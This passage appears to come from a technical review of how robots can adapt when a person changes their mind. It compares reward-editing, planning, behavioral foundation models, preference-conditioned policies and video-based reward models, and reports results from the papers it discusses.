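| 2 | The bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add distance from the laptop |
| 3 | The bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Mask the bowl feature |
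| 4 | A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| 5 | The phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Generalize from the laptop to electronics |

At stage 4, a robot whose features cover only the laptop still behaves correctly, because steering around the laptop also moves the coffee away from the phone. The person has no reason to complain until stage 5, when the laptop is gone and the gap in the features shows. A person who judges a robot by one good rollout can miss such a gap, much as ROSETTA's annotator approved a policy whose reward code set the target too high above an apple.

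Across this sequence and two others, one about carrying a candle and one about carrying a bowling ball, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept its high scores on earlier and later stages. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as the edits accumulated. They added irrelevant features, failed to broaden old ones and overfit to the current stage.

The researchers treat the first remark as a mistake, although the later remark about ignoring the bowl sounds like a change of mind. In their design, the person wants to protect electronics from the start and never cares about the bowl. The sequences therefore test whether FLEX can recover one fixed preference from incomplete and misleading remarks. MASK could also drop a preference that someone had genuinely held, but the experiment did not measure how well it does that.

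Twelve people then typed their own corrections, five for each method, while watching a simulated arm. They saw the intended movement next to the robot's current one. On average, they rated FLEX higher than ALGAE and MFE on all five questions. The differences from ALGAE were statistically significant for task performance, understanding of intent and avoiding unwanted changes. The only significant difference from MFE was in understanding of intent (p = 0.031). The study didn't include USF, so it can't show whether people would notice the benefit of separate operations.

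Participants worked with a simulated arm because some competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. Nobody has yet corrected a physical robot running FLEX and watched it respond.

FLEX also has limits that more testing wouldn't remove. It relies on GPT-4o's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but not for personal or unusual ones. The researchers tested it only on slow handling of rigid objects, and expect that fast movements or soft materials may need more than words. If someone says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", the "even further" has no effect because FLEX already has a laptop feature. A push could supply the missing information, since the push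 rule changes weights and not features, but the experiments didn't combine FLEX with pushes.

Some requests don't fit this kind of reward. The features requested in FLEX's prompt describe the robot's position relative to objects, such as its distance from a stove. A request for a grey-purple-green tower concerns the cubes' positions relative to each other, and the robot has to build the tower in stages. Adding one distance feature would not be enough, so the system would still need a new staged reward.

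## Turning a new reward into new behaviour without retraining

A language model can write a reward function in seconds, and a push can change a robot's reward weights before the arm has finished moving. But a reward only scores behaviour, so the agent still needs a way to choose new actions based on the new scores. ROSETTA does this by training each policy for up to 100 million steps.

A robot can adapt to a new reward without retraining if it plans each movement directly from the current reward, or if its training has already covered many possible rewards. Some robots don't need a new reward either, and accept a new spoken command while moving. These robots can respond sooner than one that retrains, but they need more preparation before the person speaks.

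### Planning from the current reward

A trained policy keeps following the reward it learned from, whatever the person has said since. A planner works out its next actions from whatever reward it currently has, together with a model that predicts how the robot and the objects will move. Model predictive control (MPC) repeats this planning throughout a movement:

1. The controller receives the current state, such as the joint angles and the objects' positions.
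2. It simulates possible sequences of actions over the next H steps and adds up the reward that each would earn.
3. It keeps the best sequence it finds.
4. The robot carries out the action for the present moment.
5. The controller starts again from the state that the robot actually reached.

Constant replanning lets the controller correct for errors in its predictions. It also lets someone replace the reward between planning cycles, so the next plan optimizes for the new reward.

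Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, connected GPT-4 to a controller of this kind, which uses the physics simulator MuJoCo to make its predictions. GPT-4 doesn't invent the reward. It fills in the numbers in a list of ready-made terms, which add up as follows:

R = −Σ wᵢ × rᵢ²

Each rᵢ is the gap between a measured quantity and its target, and wᵢ is the weight of that gap. For a four-legged robot, the quantities include torso height, heading and the position of each foot. For a robot hand, they include the distance between two objects and how far a drawer is open.

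One test instruction asked the four-legged robot to lift its front right paw and then to "lift it even higher". Suppose the foot is at its target height of 0.10 m and GPT-4 raises the target to 0.20 m. The reward term for foot height has a weight of 2, so it falls from 0 to −2 × 0.1² = −0.02 at every step, and the controller can recover the lost reward only by raising the foot. GPT-4 can adjust the target incrementally because it is a number, whereas FLEX, the feature-editing system, could do nothing with "even further" because it already had a laptop feature.

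GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the motion in words, with blanks for heights, angles and speeds, and then turns the description into code that sets the reward terms. The example code in the prompt clears the old terms, with a comment that this is needed only for a new task. If GPT-4 leaves out that line, the old terms still apply, as they should when a person adds a condition. In one test, the person asked the robot to lift one paw, then to lift the diagonally opposite paw as well, and then to spin. GPT-4 therefore has to decide whether a remark adds to the goal or replaces it, as it does in ROSETTA's grounding step.

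Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. For each task, GPT-4 wrote 10 sets of reward terms, and the controller ran each set 50 times. The comparison method, Code as Policies, has the language model write programs from ready-made skills such as walking or closing the hand. They report that their system reliably handled 90% of the tasks and Code as Policies 50%. Their system's success rate was significantly higher on 11 tasks and similar on the other six.

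These percentages seem to be pass rates, which count a task as solved if at least one of several generated programs solves it. The success rate might be lower for a person who makes one remark and gets one program.

The system did worse without the template. When told to open a drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle. A planner can't make up for this if the handle is too far away to reach within H steps, because every sequence it simulates leaves the drawer shut and earns the same reward. ROSETTA's staged rewards solve a similar problem for an agent that discounts the future.

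The reward terms in Yu and colleagues' system can't change partway through a task, so GPT-4 can't write "first the purple cube, then the green one" as a single reward. In one demonstration, a person instead guided the robot hand through putting an apple in a drawer, giving an instruction for each stage. In another, a person used four successive instructions to teach the four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. The person could watch each new movement take shape and respond to it, without a new training run for each instruction.

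Planning depends on an accurate model of the world and on knowing where everything is, and a simulator supplies both. For trials on a real mobile robot with an arm, Yu and colleagues had to supply the missing information using a detector that finds named objects in camera images, a depth sensor's point cloud to fit a box around each object, and a printed marker to locate the table. The controller could also produce movements too fast for real hardware, so they added a penalty for arm speeds above a set limit. With these additions, the arm pushed and grasped objects on a table, but the researchers present this as a demonstration, not a measured success rate.

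Each new type of robot also needs its own template and list of terms. To use the system, people need to be able to put what they want into words, which Yu and colleagues say is hard for tasks such as "walk gracefully".

### Preparing policies for many preferences

A designer who knows roughly what people will ask for can train the robot for those requests in advance. Suppose a robot arm can begin a movement with action A or action B. If it begins with A and continues in the same style, its expected features are 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for smoothness. For B, they are 0.3 and 0.8. The robot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results:

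| Weights (speed, smoothness) | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.55 | Either |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.70 | B |

If the person fills the cup with coffee and the weights change from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8), the robot switches from A to B without further training, because it had already learned what each choice leads to and only the weights changed.

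This works over a whole movement because the weights separate from everything else. If the reward at each step is the features φ times the weights w, the expected total reward after taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) · w] = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] · w

where γ is the discount for each step of delay. The part in brackets on the right doesn't contain w, so the robot can learn it once and reuse it for any weights. Researchers call it the successor features of a policy, a term from a 2017 paper by Barreto and colleagues.

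Successor features show how well an existing policy would do under new weights, but the agent may not have learned the best policy for those weights. Suppose a third movement, C, would score 0.7 for both speed and smoothness. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), it would be worth 0.70, compared with 0.55 for A or B. If nobody trained C, the robot can't choose it. Natarajan and Tadepalli described an early way to handle this in 2005. Their agent stores a limited number of policies, picks a suitable one for the new weights and then improves it, so some training is still needed.

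Another option is to train one network for all the weights. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Abels and colleagues give the network the weights as an extra input, so that the same state can lead to different actions under different preferences. A network that trains only on the current weights may forget what it learned for earlier ones, so the researchers train it on each piece of experience with both the current weights and a random set used earlier. Someone who asks a robot for smooth movement, then speed, then smooth movement again should not have to wait for it to relearn the first style.

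The method also keeps a varied store of past experience, which speeds up learning for a wide range of weights, according to the survey *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023).

Like the push rule, this method can't meet a preference for something the features don't measure. Here the designer would have to add a feature and also retrain the agent, so the method suits people who change their priorities among existing features more than people who want something new.

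### Models that take a reward as a prompt

Since 2025, researchers have trained humanoid robots on features that nobody chose by hand. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as one that lets an agent produce near-optimal policies for any reward function with little or no further computation. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) uses the term more broadly to include models such as MaskedMimic and HOVER, which are prompted with goals to reach rather than rewards.

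A reward-prompted model learns a list of features φ(s) and a family of policies, one for each list of numbers z. The training program picks values of z and trains the policy for each one to maximise φ(s) · z. No person supplies a reward at this stage.

The training relies on the successor measure, which records how often a policy is expected to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less. The model can evaluate a policy under a new reward by multiplying each state's expected visits by its reward and adding up the results. The expected visits don't depend on the reward, so they remain valid when the person changes their mind.

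When a new reward arrives, the system computes it for a large sample of stored states. It then finds the z for which φ(s) · z comes closest to the reward across the sample, usually by least squares, and runs the policy for that z. The network's parameters stay the same.

This can go wrong in a way that the cube tower makes clear. Suppose a model has learned a single feature, which is 1 if the three cubes form a tower and 0 otherwise. Its sample of 1,000 states includes 60 towers, ten for each of the six possible orders. The person wants grey-purple-green, so the new reward is 1 for those ten states and 0 for the other 990. Least squares gives

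z = Σ φ(s) r(s) / Σ φ(s)² = 10 / 60 ≈ 0.17

The fitted reward is therefore 0.17 for every tower, including purple-green-grey. A policy that maximises it will build towers in any order. A better way of choosing z can't help, because the feature has the same value for all six orders.

**Speed and quality in simulation.** *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body. Earlier models of this type tended to collapse into a few policies of little use, so the researchers also trained Meta Motivo to move like people in motion-capture recordings. It took about 12 seconds to respond to a new reward: seven to score the stored states, three to find z and two to run the movement. A planning method needed at least 30 minutes, so planning can be the slower option for a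 body this complicated.

Skipping retraining makes the response faster but lowers its quality. On reward-based tasks, Meta Motivo reached 61% of the performance of TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that the researchers retrained from scratch for each reward. That may be enough for someone who wants a rough version immediately, but someone who plans to use the behaviour every day might prefer to wait for retraining.

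Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints, in *BFM-Zero*. They trained the model in simulation for about 192 million steps, with 40 motion-capture recordings as a guide. On the physical robot, that one model responded to rewards for walking at a given speed, raising the arms, sitting and crouching.

The model computes z as an average over the sampled states:

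z = (1/N) Σ r(sᵢ) B(sᵢ)

where B(s) is a list of 256 learned numbers that describes a state. It follows that the z for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their separate z's. The researchers used this to make the robot walk backwards while raising its arms, by adding the two rewards together. A person who adds a condition to an earlier request could get a combined behaviour in the same way, as long as the two don't conflict.

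Li, Luo and colleagues describe the trials on the physical robot as qualitative. In simulation, they tested 24 rewards over 500-step episodes, with at most 1 point per step. An idealised version, with full information about the robot's state and no random variation in its physics, averaged 299 points. The version that could run on a real robot averaged 222, or 26% less. The loss was 2% for imitating a motion and 11% for reaching a pose, so rewards were the least reliable kind of prompt.

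Part of the trouble came from the sample of states, because drawing a new sample can produce a different z, and so a different policy, for the same reward. Results were fairly consistent when the reward was for walking slowly forward. When it was for standing still, a few samples led to very poor behaviour, so "stop" may not be the safest request. The source of the states also mattered. States from the motion-capture recordings gave better policies for ordinary walking, while states from the robot's own practice gave better ones for less usual requests, such as crouching or turning on the spot.

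Behavioral foundation models may be better suited to whole-body movement than to handling objects. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of learned features on simulated tasks. It compared ordinary least squares with a new method, BLS, which starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts z to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states. Least squares weights all states equally, so when only a few earn a high reward, the others dominate the fit.

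| Success rate (%), average of five kinds of features | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| One cube | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Two cubes | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| Scene with several objects | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Puzzle | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| All nine tasks, including mazes | 28.7 | 35.1 |

BLS found z in less than a second on these tasks, but success on tasks with two cubes was 7.3%, so a person would be unwise to rely on such a model for a tower of three. Learning more features didn't reliably help. In one maze, success with least squares peaked at 74.3% with 50 features and fell to 9.2% with 500, although BLS stayed near 80% or above throughout.

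These models also need a reward that a computer can apply to any stored state. BFM-Zero's sample contains 400,000 states, too many for a person to rate. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, notes that direct user feedback doesn't provide such a dataset, and proposes that the robot use its existing policies to explore and find out what earns reward. Another option is reward code from a language model, since a program can score 400,000 states in seconds. Li, Luo and colleagues suggest that their design would suit language prompts, but they defined the rewards themselves in their tests. A system that combined ROSETTA's grounding and coding with a model like this would avoid the training run, but it would keep any mistakes in the code and add errors from the learned features.

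### Choosing among preferences that people have named

The features in a behavioural foundation model have no names, so a person can't tell by looking at them which preferences they cover. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) start from dimensions that people describe in words and train a policy that accepts a target for each one.

Annotators watch two videos of a robot side by side and compare them on separate dimensions, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating, instead of choosing the better one overall. An overall choice is often difficult. If one robot picks up toast with its bare gripper and the other uses a spatula but drops the toast, an annotator may not know which to call better, but can say that the first did better on plating and the second on hygiene.

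Annotators wrote the dimensions themselves for the toast task, making 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of videos under 41 labels. The researchers fixed the dimensions beforehand for the other three real tasks, so that feedback was less free than the method's name implies.

A vision-language model first learns to score a video on any named dimension. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as earlier comparison-based methods, but with a separate score for each dimension. The policy then trains on all the recorded attempts, good and bad, learning to reproduce each attempt's actions given its scores. When someone later asks for a high score on a dimension, the policy produces the kind of behaviour that earned high scores on that dimension in the recordings.

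The policy receives the scores as text. An average attempt scores 0, and a score of 2 is two standard deviations better than average. For example, when the person wants a cube in the orange bowl, the prompt gives the orange bowl a score of 2.0, the blue one −0.5 and the yellow one −0.3. If the person changes their mind, only these numbers have to change.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real arm, with about 20 runs per task for each method:

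| Success rate (%) | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Also imitating successful runs | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| One overall preference, same number of video pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| One overall preference, more pairs to match the labels | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
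| Freeform Preference Learning | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

The bowl task is the direct test of a change in preference. The comparison methods did about as well there as random placement among the three bowls, which would succeed 33% of the time. They seem to have had no way of being told which bowl to use, so their low scores are weak evidence that they lack skill. Without the bowl task, the new method still does much better, averaging 73% against 40% for the best alternative.

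In a simulated task with two pegs, the researchers trained the policy to put a nut on the right peg, then changed the target scores to specify the left one. The same policy succeeded every time on both. A policy trained on one overall preference also reached the left peg in 97% of runs, probably because a low target score is enough to specify the other peg when there are only two. With three bowls, a low score doesn't specify which of the other two the person wants.

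In the peg task, the policy also combined preferences that never appeared together in the demonstrations. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When prompted for a fast placement on the right peg, the policy took 253 steps on average, while the alternatives took between 334 and 406.

The policy still accepts only the dimensions it was trained on. If annotators never compared how close the arm came to a laptop, a person can't ask for more distance by changing a number. Torne and colleagues can add dimensions in a later round, but that requires new comparisons and another 30,000 training steps for the policy. While the robot was learning to fold shorts, annotators first judged whether each fold happened at all and later judged wrinkles and alignment. New preferences can therefore fall outside the original dimensions even when the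 task stays the same.

Someone also has to choose the target scores. Very high scores may require behaviour far outside the recordings, and the researchers leave choosing scores automatically to future work. Turning a spoken remark such as "be more careful with the plates" into numbers would require another model.

### Speaking to a robot while it moves

In Freeform Preference Learning, a person changes the scores before a run. But a person who sees the arm heading for the wrong bowl would rather say so immediately. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues built LILAC (2023) for such corrections, for example "to the right". The person steers the arm with a simple controller, and each correction changes how the arm responds to the controller. Engineers call this shared autonomy. Yu and colleagues explain that policies that learn to follow corrections need a lot of data, and that sharing control with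 a person simplifies the problem.

Two later systems, Yell At Your Robot (2024) and Hi Robot (2025), let the robot adjust its own behaviour by dividing the work between two models. A high-level model uses the camera images and the person's words to choose a short instruction for the next step. A low-level policy turns that instruction and the latest images into motor commands. If a person says "not that one, the purple one" as the arm reaches for a green cube, the high-level model can replace "pick up the green cube" with "pick up the purple cube". Nobody has to write a reward, and the low-level policy receives the same sort of instruction it was trained on.

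The division also lets the two models run at different speeds. Interpreting a remark in context takes a large model and some time, but motor commands can't be delayed, so the low-level policy keeps acting on the old instruction until a new one arrives.

Even then, the arm may not respond immediately, because many low-level policies produce actions in batches. π0.5, the policy that Torne and colleagues fine-tuned, predicts 16 actions at a time and carries out eight before it observes the scene again. At 15 actions per second, a correction that arrives just after a batch begins would not take effect for about half a second. An arm moving at 30 cm/s would travel 16 cm in that time, enough to knock over a cup. A controller can discard the remaining actions, as the researchers did in the *DeRail* tests, but it still has to wait for the high-level model.

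A two-part system could understand a correction perfectly and still fail because its low-level policy doesn't carry out the new instruction. The SwitchVLA trials showed that a policy that does well without interruptions can fail most of the time when the instruction changes while the arm is touching an object.

Corrections of this kind work best for choices among skills that the robot already has. A low-level policy that can pick up cubes of any colour can switch from green to purple, but a spoken request won't teach it to spin a ball in place if it has never done so. A correction may apply only to a single moment, while an instruction such as "always keep the coffee away from my laptop" has to last through later instructions, so the high-level model must retain it and keep issuing suitable commands. Yell At Your Robot can also retrain its high-level model on stored corrections so that the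 person has to repeat them less often, but that improvement comes only after the task.

### What each approach needs and how soon it responds

The choice of approach depends largely on which changes the designer can foresee:

| Approach | Needed in advance | When behaviour changes | Changes it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with MPC | A model of how things move, live estimates of the scene, a list of reward terms | At the next planning cycle, once the language model has set the terms | Wishes with no matching term; in Language to Rewards, rewards that change partway through a task |
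| Policies for many weights | A choice of features, training across many weights | As soon as the weights change | Wishes outside the features; with a fixed set of policies, compromises that none of them makes |
| Behavioural foundation model | Long training without rewards, stored states to score | After about 12 seconds in Meta Motivo | Differences that the learned features miss; movements far from the training data |
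| Freeform Preference Learning | Recorded attempts and 239–325 pairs of videos per real task | On the next run, with new target scores | Preferences outside the list of dimensions |
| Spoken corrections during motion | A low-level policy with many skills, a high-level model to choose among them | During the same movement, after the high-level model responds and any current batch of actions ends | Skills that the low-level policy hasn't learned |

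## General reward models trained offline and what they cost

ROSETTA's reward code needs exact positions, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. A general reward model instead takes video of the robot at work and a text description of the task, and returns a score for the robot's progress or success. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on those scores.

When the person changes their mind, someone edits the task description, and the same reward model scores the next attempts against it. If the model scores accurately for the new description, nobody has to write a new reward. But someone has to train the reward model beforehand, often on tens of thousands of videos or more, and the robot still has to train its policy afterwards.

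### How a model learns to score a video

Successful demonstrations provide cheap scores, because a robot halfway through a demonstration is probably about halfway through the task. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a network on this assumption. For frame t of a demonstration with T frames, the target score is t/T. If the description belongs to a different video, the target is 0 throughout. Training minimises

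Σ (R(frames 1 to t, right text) − t/T)² + Σ R(frames 1 to t, wrong text)²

A network trained only on successes may learn that scores always rise, so the researchers also played parts of the videos backwards. If a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup runs to frame 60 and then back to frame 40, the robot seems to drop the cup, and the target score rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.4. When the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking. Training without the reversed footage lowered this to 0.56.

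During policy training, the robot receives the predicted progress at every step, plus a bonus when it succeeds. On eight simulated tasks for which the system had no demonstrations, policies reached 79% success after 100,000 steps, compared with about 40% with the best alternative reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. Two of the tasks resembled the training data, and the other three involved a cluttered scene, a new arrangement of objects and an unfamiliar wording, "put the fruit-colored object in the box".

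ReWiND is only partly general. It was trained on about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings from many laboratories, but it also needed about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace. When Zhang and colleagues left out these local demonstrations in simulation, the ranking correlation fell to 0.18.

### How RoboReward turns successes into failures

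In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) set out to train one reward model for many robots. They also used Open X-Embodiment, which has about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Many of these repeat one task in one scene, so the researchers took at most 1,200 from each dataset in the collection. Their second source was RoboArena, a set of recordings from tests of robot policies that includes many real failures. People had already scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

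RoboReward gives one score to a whole attempt, based on how things stand at the end:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

The demonstrations all scored 5, so the researchers made lower-scoring examples by cutting videos short while keeping their descriptions, or by pairing uncut videos with different descriptions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success at "place pepper in the shelf" and none at "clean the pot on the stove".

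To change the descriptions, GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, first described the video and planned a command for each score from 1 to 4. A small version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the commands. GPT-5 mini then checked the set and rejected it if the scores didn't fit. The final dataset has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. A person checked every test example.

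Lee and colleagues used the training set to adapt the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's vision-language model. The 4B model's predictions were off by 0.845 points on average. The error was 1.075 without the shortened videos and 1.450 without either kind of artificial failure.

Training on the changed descriptions helps prepare the reward model for a person who changes their mind. When the person switches from purple-green-grey to grey-purple-green, the model has to give a video of the old tower a lower score than before. A model trained only on successes could learn to recognise a neat tower and ignore the text.

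### The benchmark of 22 models

The test set also serves as a benchmark. Lee and colleagues gave each of 22 models a video and a description, and measured the average distance between its score and the correct one. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average error, all sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
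| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before adaptation | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before adaptation | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because it helped create and check many of the labels, and the human checkers saw its reasoning. On RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people, it ranks fifth. The general-purpose models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

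Accuracy also varies widely between robots, which averages don't show. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.10 points on one set of pick-and-place videos, but by 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel. A person would find it hard to predict how accurate the model would be in their own kitchen.

### From better scores to better policies

Lee and colleagues first tested how a reward model's scoring affects learning on three simulated tasks. Policies learned almost as quickly from a model's five-level scores as from the true reward, but more slowly from a model that only predicted success or failure. They then trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy and found that more accurate models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

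They also trained a real arm on two tasks, using 6,000 steps of practice for each. An attempt lasted at most 70 steps and received one score at the end. The success rates come from 20 trials each:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

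On the monkey task, the policy trained with RoboReward succeeded 10 times and the policy trained by a person 15 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between RoboReward's 10 successes and Gemini Robotics-ER's 2. Gemini Robotics-ER is a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, but it gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed shut. When the researchers prompted it to describe the video, it generated a description in which the gripper closed around the handle and pulled.

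### Scoring during the attempt

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models that can score single moments of an attempt. They collected videos from 24 sources, picked 11 evenly spaced frames from each video, and labelled each frame from 0 to 1 by its place in the video. They used these labels to train three separate versions of Qwen3-VL 8B. One estimates progress, one judges whether the task is complete, and one decides which of two frames is closer to the goal.

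The researchers then used each version to improve a policy on simulated tasks:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% |
| All three versions added together | 55.3% |
| Comparison of two frames | 56.6% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The progress model added 3.3 percentage points, about two-thirds of the gain from the simulator's own reward. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so another training run might change the ranking.

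On real robots, Wu and colleagues instead used the progress model to score 60 recorded attempts per task, then retrained the policy to imitate the better ones. Success rates rose on all four tasks, including from 46.7% to 61.7% for opening a drawer. When Qwen3-VL scored the attempts without their extra training, the drawer success rate fell to 18.3%, so retraining on poor scores can be worse than not retraining at all.

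Labels based on time don't work for failed attempts, because a robot that drops a cup halfway through has no obvious progress score. *Robometer* gets around this with comparisons, which only require knowing that a failure is worse than a successful attempt at the same task. Its training set of more than one million trajectories could therefore include many unlabelled failures. On new scenes, the correlation between the model's ranking of attempts and the true ranking was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons and 0.64 with failures as well.

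Training with Robometer's scores raised a real robot arm's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward 4B's scores, the arm reached 55%. Each group reports that its own model did best, which makes the rankings hard to trust. In Wu and colleagues' simulated test, Robometer brought the policy to 57.4% and RoboReward 8B to 53.4%, below the starting point. But that test needed a score every ten steps, and RoboReward was trained to score complete attempts.

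### How a wrong score misleads the robot

In *Robometer*'s trials on a real robot arm, RoboReward often gave top scores when the arm picked up the wrong object. The system treated the high score as success and ended the attempt early, so the arm received a reward for the mistake and had no chance to correct it.

An invented example shows why such errors can do so much damage. Suppose an arm succeeds in 20% of its attempts to pick up the correct cube and 60% of its attempts to pick up a wrong one that is easier to reach. A perfect scorer gives 1 for the correct cube and 0 for the wrong one. If the scorer also gives 1 to half of the wrong pickups, an attempt at the wrong cube scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 on average, compared with 0.20 for the correct one, so training makes the arm more likely to go for the wrong cube.

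Missing a success does less harm here. If the scorer missed half of the correct pickups but made no other mistakes, the correct cube would earn 0.10 and the wrong one nothing. The arm would still learn to favor the correct cube, but more slowly. The benchmark's average error doesn't distinguish these cases, because it treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low.

After a person changes their mind, the robot is often best at the behaviour they no longer want, because it has just learned it. A reward model that scores the tower the person originally wanted slightly too high could therefore keep the arm building it.

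Correct scores may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues found that ReWiND didn't help a policy that confidently did the wrong task. They attribute this to the time needed to unlearn bad behaviour and to a training rule that kept the new policy close to the old one. A robot that always builds purple-green-grey never produces a grey-purple-green tower for the reward model to reward.

### What the tests cover

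The main tests in these four papers ask whether a robot completed a task, how far it got, or which attempt was better. They say little about manner. If a person says "the same, but slower", the models may have no way to score the difference:

- RoboReward's rubric looks at the final state and ignores time limits.
- Wu and colleagues' progress model sees the current image, sometimes with the first one, and a still image doesn't show speed.
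- Robometer samples eight frames from each video, so a ten-second movement and a twenty-second movement along the same path look almost identical.
- ReWiND's target score reaches 1 at the end of a demonstration, however long it lasts.

Training can even favour fast movement when the request was for slow movement. In RoboReward's real-robot tests, each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.97. If an attempt ends when the task is done, success after 35 steps earns 0.97³⁵, or 0.34, and success after 70 steps earns 0.12. A robot would earn almost three times as much for the faster movement, unless the reward model gave that movement a much lower score.

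Robometer's data comes closest to covering how a task is done, not just whether it is completed. The training videos include instructions such as "stir 3 times", and one evaluation task asks the robot to place an object while avoiding another. But the model can't measure contact forces, so it would struggle to tell a gentle grip from a firm one until something visibly bent or broke.

These tests also don't cover cases where a person changes their mind. The models receive one complete description, with no record of earlier requests. They would need a grounding step like ROSETTA's to score a remark such as "other one actually".

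In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues paired every video with every description for 17 simulated tasks that were new to the model. ReWiND separated matching pairs from mismatched ones more clearly than the alternatives did. This shows that the score responds to a new goal, but not whether the model can handle an instruction that keeps half of the old goal and reverses the rest.

### What is paid once and what is paid every time

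A reward model moves much of the work to before the person arrives, but each new preference still has a cost:

| Cost | How often | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting videos | Once | 45,072 training examples for RoboReward, mostly from existing recordings; over a million trajectories for Robometer |
| Labelling | Once | Several language-model queries per relabelled video for RoboReward; about two minutes of manual work per data source for Robometer |
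| Training the reward model | Once | Four H200 GPUs for about two days for Robometer |
| Local demonstrations | Once per workspace | About 75–100 for ReWiND |
| Writing the new text | Every preference | One description |
| Scoring | Every preference | At least 86 calls for RoboReward's real-robot tasks; about 76,800 for Wu and colleagues' simulated tasks |
| Training the policy | Every preference | 6,000 steps for RoboReward; up to 45 minutes for Robometer; an hour for ReWiND |
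| Human supervision | Every preference | Resetting the scene; for ReWiND, also signalling success |

The two figures for scoring calls are estimates. RoboReward scores each attempt once, and an attempt lasts up to 70 steps, so 6,000 steps require at least 86 calls. Wu and colleagues trained for about 768,000 steps with one call every ten steps, or about 76,800 calls. Their progress model took 0.36 seconds per call, so making the calls one after another would take about 7.7 hours. The version that compares two frames took about seven seconds per call, so the same number of calls would take more than six days.

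The training times also assume that the robot starts with a policy that can do something useful. Someone has to train that policy first, and a request far outside its abilities could take much longer to learn.

If preparing a reward model takes a one-off amount of work F, and each preference takes further work v, the average work per preference is F/n + v, where n is the number of preferences the model serves. Training Robometer took about 192 GPU-hours, or about 19 GPU-hours per preference for one person with ten preferences. But the researchers released the model, and across 10,000 preferences the share falls to just over a minute of GPU time. v stays the same however many people use the model. Freeform Preference Learning's video pairs also need labelling only once, but they cover a single task, so fewer people can share that work.

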